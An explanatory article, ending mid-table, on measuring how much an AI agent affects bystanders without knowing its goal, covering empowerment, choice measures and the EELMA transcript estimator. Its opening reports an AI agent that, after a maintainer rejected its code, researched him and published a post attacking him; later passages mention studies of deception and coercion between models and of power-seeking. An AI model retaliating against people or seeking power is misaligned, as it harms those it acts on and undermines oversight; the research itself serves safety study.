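# Measuring how consequential an AI agent is for others without knowing its goal

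## What it means for an agent to be consequential

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, for example in a computer network, a warehouse or a market, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Its actions often affect people it does not serve. One person's scheduling assistant may book the last free meeting room, and a coding agent may change a program that thousands of other people depend on. The people affected may not know what the agent is trying to do, but they still have reason to ask how consequential it is for them, meaning how much it can expand or reduce what they are able to achieve. Researchers in AI safety and in information theory (the mathematics of uncertainty and communication) have proposed several quantities that measure parts of this without information about the agent's goal.

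In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, turned it down because the project's policy is that a human who understands the changes should be behind any new code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post that attributed the refusal to prejudice and insecurity. The maintainers were in the observer's position, since they did not know who had started the agent, which model it ran on or what its instructions were.

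The agent's operator later said anonymously that its assignment was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and denied ordering the attack. After reading that statement, Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post by itself, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The motive stayed uncertain, but Shambaugh thought the consequences did not depend on it, since such personal attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace whichever account is true.

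### Four questions about influence

"How much does this agent matter?" can mean several things, and an agent can rate high on one of them and zero on another.

"Consequential" can refer to how much the agent *could* change. A caretaker with keys to every office could greatly affect the people who work there, even without ever using the keys. The crabby-rathbun agent could search public records, publish on a blog and comment on other people's projects well before it attacked anybody. Empowerment is a measure of this kind. It expresses in bits how much control a party's actions can give it over later states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that it measures the ability to change the future, whether or not the party uses that ability.

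How much the agent actually changes is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between language models, compares how often one model approves another's proposal when the other has been instructed to exert undue influence and when it hasn't. It also separates the shift in approval that comes with the instruction from the shift that comes with an actual attempt at influence, because a model can receive the instruction and make no attempt.

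Past results are a poor guide to ability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a two-player game in which one player earns 6.711 against an opponent who plays badly. Against a good opponent, the most the player can guarantee is 4.737. The higher figure depends on both players, just as how well or badly a person does alongside an AI agent depends on both the person and the agent.

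It also matters *whose* possibilities change. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager's options grow while the rest of the team finds it harder to meet, so a single total over everyone could be near zero. The paper therefore distinguishes the user, whom the assistant serves, from the bystander, who acts in the same environment but whom the assistant doesn't serve. The agent's own control is different from its effect on either of them. An agent may become more capable without reducing anyone's options, and one with little control may still limit where others can go by blocking a corridor.

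Finally, an observer may want to know whether the behaviour *serves a goal*. Something can have large effects without one, as when a flood changes a whole town. Definitions of an AI agent differ on whether a goal is necessary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition requires only that an agent perceive its environment and act on it, while Shavit and colleagues require actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality on separate scales, so a system can have large effects and a very simple goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) measures goal-directedness itself, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the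 extent that ascribing goals to it helps predict its behaviour.

An agent with a goal is likely to look for another way to reach it when a bystander blocks the first, whereas a timer that locks a door at six will do the same thing tomorrow whatever anyone puts in its way. The agent may also pursue a goal its makers didn't intend while remaining competent in new conditions, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

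### The common model

Most of the measures use the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting distribution over states. A state describes the situation at one moment. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, what happens next depends only on the present situation and the options it offers, not on how the party got there. If the past matters, the modeller has to include it in the state. For example, if a door jams after three attempts, the state must record the number of attempts so far.

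A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is a complete description of behaviour with no motive in it. Motive enters through the reward function R, which assigns a number to each transition, so that one goal corresponds to one reward function. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

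V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ]

Here γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step of delay and 0.81 after two. Garrido-Merchán requires γ < 1, which keeps an endless sum finite. *Learning to Play* also allows γ = 1, which is fine in a task that ends.

In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a corridor has a left, a middle and a right cell. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Entering the right cell earns a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens. With γ = 0.9, the value of the middle cell under the best policy satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because the agent tries again one step later after a failed step. The solution is about 0.976. The left cell, one move further from the reward, has a value of about 0.857.

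The middle cell of the corridor is better than the left one only because of the reward at the right-hand end. An observer who does not know the relevant goal can therefore either leave rewards out of the calculation or repeat it for many reward functions. A measure's goal space is the set of reward functions it averages or searches over, together with the weight each one gets. Attainable utility is the highest expected reward a party could still obtain for a given reward function. An observer can use it to measure impact by tracking how it changes for many reward functions at once.

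The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a calculation covers. Salge and colleagues discuss a maze with five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put), where a horizon of n steps gives 5ⁿ possible action sequences, so there are five for one step and 3,125 for five steps. Short horizons take less computation but can miss a great deal. For example, a one-step calculation misses the effect of locking a yard's outer gate on someone who can't get out of the yard in one step.

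With several parties the model becomes a multi-agent MDP, which game theorists call a stochastic game or Markov game. Each party now has its own actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do together. That sounds much harder, but there is a useful shortcut. If everyone else follows a fixed policy, the remaining party faces an ordinary MDP, as Garrido-Merchán shows. Its transition probabilities are averages over what the others might do, weighted by their policies:

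T_B(s′ | s, a_B) = Σ π_A(a_A | s) T(s′ | s, a_A, a_B), summed over the AI agent's actions a_A

for a bystander B and one AI agent A. In effect the agent becomes part of the bystander's surroundings. An observer can then compare what the bystander could do under one agent policy with what the bystander could do under another, and the agent's own reward function appears nowhere in the comparison.

The shortcut fails when policies change. If the agent keeps learning from the bystander, the transition probabilities change over time, and the bystander no longer faces a stable problem. Yang and colleagues avoid this by holding the simulated humans' policies fixed while they evaluate an assistant. They acknowledge that real people may adapt after repeated losses, but their calculation leaves out anything a person might do to recover from them.

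### Uncertainty and information

Some measures do without rewards altogether and ask how closely later states depend on actions. They need two definitions. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

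I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X.

If a person sets a light switch to on or off with equal probability and the lamp always follows it, the mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is 0. If a loose contact gives the wrong result one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. If the wiring is perfect but the person always leaves the switch on, the lamp never changes, so its entropy and the mutual information are both 0, even though the person could turn the light off at any moment. Mutual information under the policy a party actually follows is therefore a poor measure of what the party could do. Empowerment is instead the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce, which here is 1 bit.

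Recorded data can also make an agent seem more influential than it is. If someone flips a disconnected switch every evening just as a timer turns on a lamp, the flips correlate perfectly with the light but don't cause it. Salge and colleagues therefore define the relevant probabilities by intervention, which means setting the action from outside and observing what follows. An observer who can't intervene has to rule out common causes in some other way.

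### What "goal-agnostic" promises

A measure is goal-agnostic if it does not take the agent's objective as an input. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents one example. Its estimator takes triples of an observation, an action and a later observation. The prompts in the experiments gave the language models goals to elicit varied behaviour, but the estimate used neither goals nor rewards. Such a method is useful because a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks can overlook an agent that pursues something outside the list.

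The agent's goal and the bystander's goal are separate unknowns, and a measure may require only one of them, or neither. The assistant that Yang and colleagues study learns to increase the user's control in general, without observing the user's or the bystander's goal.

An observer who measures empowerment has to make many choices about how to apply it, and four matter most. Salge and colleagues report that such choices can affect the outcome, although they call empowerment task-independent "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters".

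*States.* Someone has to decide which situations count as different states. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, and a program that treats every sentence as a new state gets the probabilities wrong. Song and colleagues address this by mapping texts with similar meanings to similar numerical representations. A description that is too coarse is just as harmful. For example, a model that records only people's locations will show no change when an agent ruins someone's reputation.

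Song and colleagues pick the later moment at random rather than a fixed number of steps ahead. More distant moments are less likely to be picked, and the discount factor γ sets how quickly the probability falls. At γ = 0.9, the moment is about ten steps ahead on average, so effects that take a thousand steps to appear hardly count.

An agent's effect is the difference between what happens with it and a baseline, which may be an agent that does nothing, the starting state, or an agent that follows a reference policy. Yang and colleagues use a reference assistant, for example one that picks its actions at random. In the negotiation runs of *Inter-Agent Influence*, the comparison model also negotiates, but fairly. In the matplotlib episode, the agent's effect includes the maintainers' extra review work if the baseline is a world without the agent, but only the attack if the baseline is an agent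 that submits code and accepts a refusal.

The goal space can matter even when no reward function appears in the formula. Song and colleagues assume that rewards are spread evenly across states when they connect an agent's control to its general capability. If the states worth reaching are few and close together, an agent with little control overall may still reach them easily, and one with wide control may gain nothing from it.

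A goal-agnostic measure doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. An agent that locks a door removes the same option whether the door leads to a library or a gas leak, so it gets the same score in both cases, even though the lock protects people only in the second.

### A hall with four doors

A small example is enough to compare the measures by hand. A bystander stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. The bystander can stay in the hall or try one of the doors, so there are five possible actions. The hall and the four rooms are the five states the bystander could be in after one step.

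An AI agent acts first and has three options. It can leave the doors alone. It can lock doors 3 and 4, so that trying either leaves the bystander in the hall. Or it can scramble the doors, so that any door leads to one of the four rooms with equal probability. The bystander can stay in the hall whichever option the agent takes.

| Bystander's action | Doors left alone | Doors 3 and 4 locked | Doors scrambled |
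|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Hall | Hall | Hall |
| Try door 1 | Room 1 | Room 1 | Random room |
| Try door 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 | Random room |
| Try door 3 | Room 3 | Hall | Random room |
| Try door 4 | Room 4 | Hall | Random room |

Each of the three right-hand columns gives the transition probabilities of a separate MDP for the bystander. The natural baseline is the column in which the agent leaves the doors alone. The observer knows the table but not why the agent acts as it does. The agent may have locked the doors to save heat, to keep the bystander away from something, or because of a fault.

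Locking makes two rooms unreachable, while scrambling leaves every room reachable but takes away the bystander's power to choose one. Yang and colleagues consider this difference important because a measure based only on which states remain reachable can miss a loss of influence when chance or other parties decide who ends up where. Which intervention is worse depends on the bystander's goal. A bystander who needs room 1 loses nothing from the locking but a good deal from the scrambling. For one who needs room 3, locking is worse, since a scrambled door at least offers a chance of getting there.

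## Empowerment: control measured as information

When all four doors work, the bystander in the hall can choose to end up in any of five places. Empowerment measures that freedom in bits. The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) while looking for a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or a person. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In board games such as Othello, keeping many moves available helps a player, other things being equal.

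Counting the available actions isn't enough, because several actions can have the same result. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control. They therefore borrowed channel capacity from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telegraph line is the most information that can get through it, however the sender chooses the signals. In their version the actions are the signals, the environment is the line, and what the agent senses later is the message that arrives:

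Eₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ | Sₜ = s), where the maximum is over all probability distributions p(aⁿ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions that the party fixes in advance, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the state n steps later. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the set of actions, but not on the party's policy.

If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the party can reach. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment over one step and log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits over five.

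Klyubin and colleagues then placed a box on the grid. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, five-step empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's possible final positions add to the number of outcomes. If the agent can't perceive the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push it. The original definition therefore counts only control over what the agent can sense. That makes sense for an animal deciding where to go, but it would leave out the effect of an agent cutting a village's telephone line without noticing. An observer interested in effects on others should instead measure control over the actual state of the environment, as Song and colleagues do.

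### Finding the maximum

When outcomes are uncertain, calculating empowerment requires a search for the best way of choosing the actions. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe it for a single starting state s and a finite list of actions, where a whole sequence counts as one action.

1. Give every action the same probability. Any other start works too, provided that no probability is zero, because the later steps can't revive an action that starts at zero.
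2. Calculate how likely each later state is under these probabilities: p(s′) = Σ p(a) T(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions.
3. Score each action by how much its outcomes stand out from this average: d(a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) log₂ [T(s′ | s, a) / p(s′)], summed over the later states.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until Σ p(a) d(a), the current estimate of empowerment, has almost stopped changing.

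Suppose a person can stay in a room or try its only door, which sticks half the time. With equal probabilities, staying scores 0.42 and trying the door scores 0.21, so the first estimate is their average, 0.311 bits. The first update reduces the probability of trying the door to 0.46 and raises the estimate to 0.317, and the next raises it to 0.320. The estimate settles at 0.322 bits, with the person trying the door 40% of the time and staying 60% of the time because the outcome of staying is certain.

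Calculating empowerment is a concave problem, so the search can't get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also notes that the calculation for one state needs no results from its neighbours. However, the number of action sequences grows quickly with the horizon, and the calculation has to be repeated for every state of interest, so the total amount of computation becomes large.

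Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, get around this by training "skills", which are rules of behaviour whose outcomes are as easy to tell apart as possible. The information these skills carry about later states is a lower bound on empowerment. A second policy then learns to seek states where the bound is high. In Crafter, a survival game, agents trained this way built houses at night when enemies appeared. An observer can use a lower bound to establish that a party has at least a certain amount of control, but not that it has no more.

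### The hall in bits

With the doors left alone, each of the bystander's five actions leads to a different place, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. With doors 3 and 4 locked, the bystander can reach only the hall and two rooms, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

The algorithm finds the second figure in one update. When all the actions are equally likely, the bystander ends up in the hall 60% of the time, because staying, trying door 3 and trying door 4 all lead there. The update lowers the probability of each of these three actions to 1/9 and raises that of each working door to 1/3, which makes the three reachable places equally likely.

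Scrambling leaves all five places reachable, but each of the four doors now leads to a random room, so the choice of door makes no difference. The later state shows only whether the bystander stayed or tried a door. This information is greatest when the bystander does each half the time, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. Scrambling therefore lowers the bystander's empowerment by 1.32 bits, and locking lowers it by 0.74 bits.

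### Control that a party actually uses

A real person seldom picks actions in the way that maximizes information. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines effective empowerment for this reason. It is the mutual information between a party's current action and a later state under the policies that everyone in the environment actually follows:

E_eff(π, s) = I^π(A; S⁺ | S = s)

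S⁺ is the state a random number of steps ahead, with larger numbers of steps less likely. The training objective in that work sums these values over time, discounting later ones, while Song and colleagues average them over the states an agent visits. Both versions need only samples of real behaviour, so they can be estimated from an agent's text transcripts. Effective empowerment cannot exceed the capacity for the same actions and later states, because capacity is the maximum over all candidate policies, including the one in use.

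Suppose a bystander picks each of the five actions with probability 1/5, and let S⁺ be the state one step later. If the doors are left alone, effective empowerment is again 2.32 bits. If two doors are locked, the bystander ends up in the hall with probability 0.6 and in each open room with probability 0.2. Each action has a certain outcome, so effective empowerment equals the entropy of that distribution, 1.37 bits. In the scrambled hall, the later state shows only whether the bystander stayed, which happens with probability 0.2, so effective empowerment is 0.72 bits.

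In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) credit the distinction between the two quantities to Capdepuy, who earlier called them "potential" and "actualized" empowerment. Their version of effective empowerment measures the information between later states and a skill drawn uniformly at random, whereas the version above uses a single action instead of a skill. Two papers can therefore report different effective empowerment for the same agent.

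### Why a decided party scores zero

Effective empowerment has an odd property, familiar from the light switch that someone always leaves on. It is easiest to derive with the mutual information written the other way round, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) do in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*:

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s)

If the party always takes the same action in state s, the first term is zero. The second term can't be negative or exceed the first, so it is zero too. The party's effective empowerment in that state is therefore zero, however much depends on the action.

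A bystander who always goes to room 1 has zero effective empowerment in all three versions of the hall, even though scrambling cuts this person's chance of getting there to one in four. The bystander who picks at random, and may not care about any of the rooms, has the full 2.32 bits while the doors work.

The same applies to an AI agent that locks doors 3 and 4 every time it enters the hall. Its effective empowerment there is zero, even though locking the doors removes two of the bystander's options. If it locked them on only 1% of visits, it could score at most 0.08 bits, the entropy of a 1-in-100 event. A low score is therefore not a sign that an agent is harmless. Its actions may have no effect, or they may have a large effect and the agent almost always takes the same one.

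*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a writing assistant to fill in text that the person would very probably have written anyway. The entropy of the person's next action is an upper limit on its effective empowerment, so the person gives up little control by letting the assistant write predictable text. A pre-trained language model estimates how predictable the text is. This works as long as predictable text is unimportant, but some predictable text is important, such as a person's signature at the end of a contract.

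### What a party could do, believes it can do, and does

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also distinguish objective from subjective empowerment. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes an agent as acting on explicit beliefs about the world and preferences over what it will observe. Objective empowerment is calculated with the true transition probabilities. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities instead, so it measures the control the agent believes it has.

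In the hall, false "locked" signs on doors 3 and 4 would leave the bystander's objective empowerment at 2.32 bits but lower the subjective figure to 1.58 for anyone who trusted the signs. Secretly locking the doors would instead lower the objective figure and leave the subjective one unchanged. An agent can thus leave people's physical options intact and still take away control they would have used, and a measure computed only from the true transition probabilities will not detect this loss.

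Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential from actual empowerment, using an example from Polani, one of the inventors of the measure. A footballer with the ball could kick it in many directions, so their potential empowerment is high. In front of an open goal, a footballer who wants to score has only one option, so their actual empowerment is lower.

Their worked example is a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Until it sees the cue, left and right both lead to an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. Visiting the cue is the second, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. If it enters an arm, it is trapped there and its empowerment falls to 0 bits. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different predictable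 results and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

The maze doesn't change when the agent looks at the cue. An outsider who already knew where the cheese was would calculate an empowerment of 1.585 bits from the start. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment never falls when the calculation includes more knowledge of the present situation. Withholding information from people can therefore reduce their control, just as locking a door can.

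The maze agent that always wants cheese has zero actual empowerment throughout, because it always visits the cue and then takes the cheese. Wilson and colleagues therefore consider actual empowerment too narrow for a general measure of agency. They would most like to measure true empowerment, which is what an agent can really do given both its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but they have no working definition of it yet.

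### A simpler measure of choice

Computing another party's empowerment requires a list of its possible actions and a way to try them out, usually a simulator. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) replaces empowerment with three measures of "choice" so that a helper can learn only from watching. Discrete choice is the number of states the other party can reach in n steps under its own policy. Entropic choice is the entropy of its state n steps later. Immediate choice, which takes the least computation, is the entropy of its next action, and it assumes that different actions lead to different states.

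In one of their tests, the helper has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while another agent goes through to reach an apple. The helper gets no reward for the apple. Across three kinds of environment, helpers that increased the other agent's choice did about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

Effective empowerment is entropic choice minus the uncertainty about the later state that remains once the action is known. If every action's outcome is certain, that uncertainty is zero and the two measures are equal. In the scrambled hall, the uncertainty is large. For the bystander who picks actions uniformly, the measures compare as follows.

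| Measure | Doors left alone | Doors 3 and 4 locked | Doors scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 2.32 bits | 1.37 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Discrete choice | 5 states | 3 states | 5 states |
| Entropic choice | 2.32 bits | 1.37 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Immediate choice | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

Entropic choice counts the randomness of the scrambled doors as the bystander's freedom. Franzmeyer and colleagues guard against one form of this error by holding the helper's actions fixed in the calculation, so a helper can't raise the score by moving at random. That doesn't help here, because the agent chooses only to scramble the doors, and the resulting room is random. Immediate choice also misses the locked doors. These measures suit mazes and similar settings where actions mostly have their intended effects, but they are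 risky for judging an agent that might make other people's actions unreliable.

### The button and the notebook

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers penalizing an AI agent for its own empowerment, so that it would avoid positions from which it could easily do damage. Ideally, for example, a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it did not intend to use the water there. The paper also explains why the idea would not quite work as it stands.

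Amodei and colleagues conclude that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment more than how large its impact is. An agent that can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has one bit of empowerment, because its two options lead to at most two outcomes, however many homes are affected. An agent with twenty separate switches, each for a single home, would have 20 bits. An agent also gains a great deal of empowerment if somebody writes down everything it does. If it makes ten moves with five options each, the 9,765,625 possible records give it 23.2 bits of empowerment, even though the record may never matter to anyone.

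*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes an exact counterpart to the notebook, in which an agent's m binary actions only set an irrelevant variable and its empowerment over that variable is m bits. The obvious remedy is to leave such variables out. Ji, Lin and colleagues count only the agent's inventory in Crafter, because an agent rewarded for control over its own health might learn skills that damage it. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations about which the agent has preferences. That would exclude the notebook, but an observer would have to know what the agent wants, and empowerment was attractive because it avoided that requirement. If the observer picks the variables instead, they don't need to know the agent's goal, but they must judge what matters to the people around it.

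Leaving out variables doesn't help in the button case, because the power supply matters and the agent still has only two options. Applying the measure to the residents helps more. If each household could turn one lamp on or off independently, a power cut would take one bit from each, or a million bits in total. Yang and colleagues take a similar approach, measuring a bystander's loss of empowerment under different policies of the agent. But the measured loss is large only if one of the policies compared presses the button. The original worry was about an agent that merely gets into a position to press it, so an observer has to consider both what the agent does to the residents and what it could do.

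Penalizing an agent's empowerment can also backfire. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent might destroy a vase to lose the option of breaking it later. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that penalizing only reductions in empowerment would miss some side effects. For example, if an agent emptied a library in room 4 and filled the room with broken chairs, the bystander could still choose among five different places and would still have 2.32 bits of empowerment.

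### Does the result depend on how actions are described?

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) rejects empowerment as a measure of side effects because it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". The paper makes this objection in one sentence and gives no example. Whether the objection is correct depends on which kind of empowerment is meant and on what changes in the encoding.

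Renaming actions, or listing one action several times, has no effect on capacity. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005) that actions with the same effect can count as one logical action. If the bystander in the untouched hall had 96 buttons that all meant "stay" and four that each opened a different door, empowerment would still be log₂ 5, because the best distribution can give 95 of the "stay" buttons zero probability.

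Whether two actions have the same effect depends on how the outcome is described. The same paper compares turning a page with the left hand and with the right. The effects are the same if only the visible page counts, but different if the feeling in the hands counts too. Wilson and colleagues encountered this problem with their maze. A standard software version of it records position, reward and context separately, which makes the three actions distinguishable from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue.

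Capacity also changes when the encoding changes what a party can do in one step. If the model of the hall splits "try a door" into walking to it and pushing it, but still records only which room the bystander is in, the bystander is in the hall after one step whatever they do. One-step empowerment is therefore zero, while two-step empowerment is again 2.32 bits. This part of the complaint still holds, though a longer horizon can fix the problem when the observer knows that the steps have become shorter.

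*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and gives a case in which empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps. A similar alternation occurs for a visitor who starts in a hall and has to move at every step, from the hall to one of four rooms or from any room back to the hall. The visitor has 2 bits of control over where they will be after one step, none after two and 2 again after three. The newer definitions remove the alternation by drawing the later moment at random, but the observer still has to choose how far ahead that moment usually is.

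Renaming or duplicating actions doesn't change effective empowerment if the policy comes from observed behaviour. A person who stays in the hall one time in five has the same effective empowerment whether they always use one "stay" button or spread their presses over 96. But duplicates can change the result when an observer doesn't know the policy and assumes that all listed actions are equally likely. With the 100 buttons above, this assumption puts the bystander in the hall 96% of the time, and effective empowerment drops from 2.32 to 0.32 bits although the hall is the same. The uniform bystander behind the locked doors shows a smaller version of this effect, scoring 1.37 bits instead of 1.58 because three of the five equally likely actions lead to the hall.

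## Estimating the control of language-model agents from their transcripts

The bystander's effective empowerment in the hall is easy to calculate because a table lists every state and every probability. A language-model agent, meaning a program in which a model such as GPT-4o reads text and replies with actions, leaves only a transcript of what it read and did. Song and colleagues built EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) to estimate effective empowerment from such transcripts. The work began in MATS, a research programme for AI safety. The project page, MATS's *EELMA* (2025), says the work was motivated by growing concern that agents might start to seek power, at a time when researchers had no empirical way to measure how much power agents had.

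### Why counting states fails

The simplest method is to count how often each outcome follows each action. If an agent stepped left from a certain square 40 times and was later in the corner in 30 of those cases, the estimated probability of the corner after that step is 0.75. With enough such counts, we can estimate all the probabilities needed to calculate mutual information.

This fails for text because a program that compares strings treats every new wording as a new state. If each description occurs only once, each "state" has a single recorded action, so its estimate is zero, as it is for a party that always makes the same choice. New wording can also raise the estimate. If the starting text is always the same but no later text occurs twice, each outcome appears to follow from only one action, and the estimate equals the entropy of the actions even if they have no effect.

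### Two scores and a subtraction

EELMA instead learns which later texts tend to follow which actions.

1. A pre-trained text model turns each observation and action into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small added network shortens the list to 32 numbers.
2. For each observation o and action a, the program picks a later observation o* from the same transcript. The probability of a delay of k steps is (1 − γ)γᵏ.
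3. The program learns a score f(o, a, o*) that is high for the observation that really came later and low for observations from other transcripts. It chooses among 256 candidates at a time.
4. It also learns a score g(o, o*) for the same task without the action.
5. It subtracts g from f and averages the difference over the transcripts.

Steps 3 and 4 use a training method called InfoNCE. For f, it maximizes the average of

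log [ exp f(o, a, o*) / ( (1/K) Σ exp f(o, a, oⱼ) ) ]

where the sum covers all K = 256 candidates. With ideal training the scores become

f(o, a, o*) = log [ P(o* | o, a) / P(o*) ] + C₁(o, a)

g(o, o*) = log [ P(o* | o) / P(o*) ] + C₂(o)

The overall frequency of the later text, P(o*), is the same in both, so it cancels in the subtraction:

f − g = log [ P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o) ] + C₁(o, a) − C₂(o)

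Effective empowerment is the average of the logarithm on the right. In the scrambled hall, a bystander who picks uniformly among the five actions ends up in the hall one time in five. Staying makes that outcome certain, or five times as likely as usual, which contributes 2.32 bits. Trying a door gives each room a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/5, which contributes 0.32 bits. The bystander stays with probability 0.2 and tries a door with probability 0.8, so the average is 0.72 bits, the same as under the definition.

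### The term that has to vanish

The estimate equals effective empowerment only if C₁(o, a) − C₂(o) averages to zero. These terms arise because InfoNCE rewards only choosing the right candidate. For example, adding 3 to the scores of all 256 candidates changes neither the choice nor the value of the formula above. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) likewise gives the best score as the log ratio plus a term that depends only on the starting data.

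Song and colleagues write that both terms vanish at the best solution as K grows without limit, but acknowledge that real training can leave a bias. A shift common to all candidates cancels out of the formula for any K, so adding candidates alone would not remove it. Using the whole expression in the formula instead of the raw score would remove the shift.

The subtraction comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment. The leftover did little harm there, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change which behaviour is best. The leftover matters much more to an observer who wants to know how much control an agent has, or which of two agents has more.

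If the leftover averaged −0.8 bits in the scrambled hall, the estimate would be −0.08, although true mutual information is never negative. Song and colleagues report some negative estimates and attribute them to limited samples and approximation error. They describe the estimate as a lower bound that falls below zero. However, the estimate is the difference between two InfoNCE objectives, and although each objective is a lower bound, their difference can be too high or too low.

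*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that an InfoNCE estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. EELMA's results for web agents are below 1 bit, but this limit applies before the subtraction. A webpage's text alone may carry many bits about which page comes next, and training would then gain little from learning what the action adds.

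The scores also capture prediction without control. If someone flips a disconnected switch just as a timer turns on a lamp, the switch predicts the light but doesn't control it. In a transcript, the prompt can be a common cause like the timer. If different prompts send an agent to different sides of a grid, its first step and its position ten steps later both follow from the prompt, so the step can predict the position without causing it. The estimator can't correct for this because it doesn't use the goal.

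### Validation in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in text versions of two games where they could also count the underlying states. GPT-4o-mini played in a 5-by-5 gridworld, where it was shut in by fixed boxes, shut in by boxes it could push, or had an open route between fixed boxes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, where it had to rearrange four disks on three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which allows 81 arrangements.

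EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the count-based values. The estimates also varied sensibly, with a low score for an agent that could only go back and forth between two squares and higher scores when there were boxes to push. However, the count-based values used as ground truth came from recorded play, so they have the same problem with prompts that shape both the present action and the later position. The agreement shows that EELMA can recover the statistics of the transcripts, but not that these statistics measure causal influence.

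In a test with varied language, a small model paraphrased the game descriptions. It changed one stack of disks labelled 4, 3, 2, 1 to "'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'". The table gives the average estimate in bits and the typical error for individual states (the root mean square difference from the counts).

| Method | Gridworld average | Gridworld error | Hanoi average | Hanoi error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
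| Counting, fixed wording | 0.134 | reference | 0.295 | reference |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
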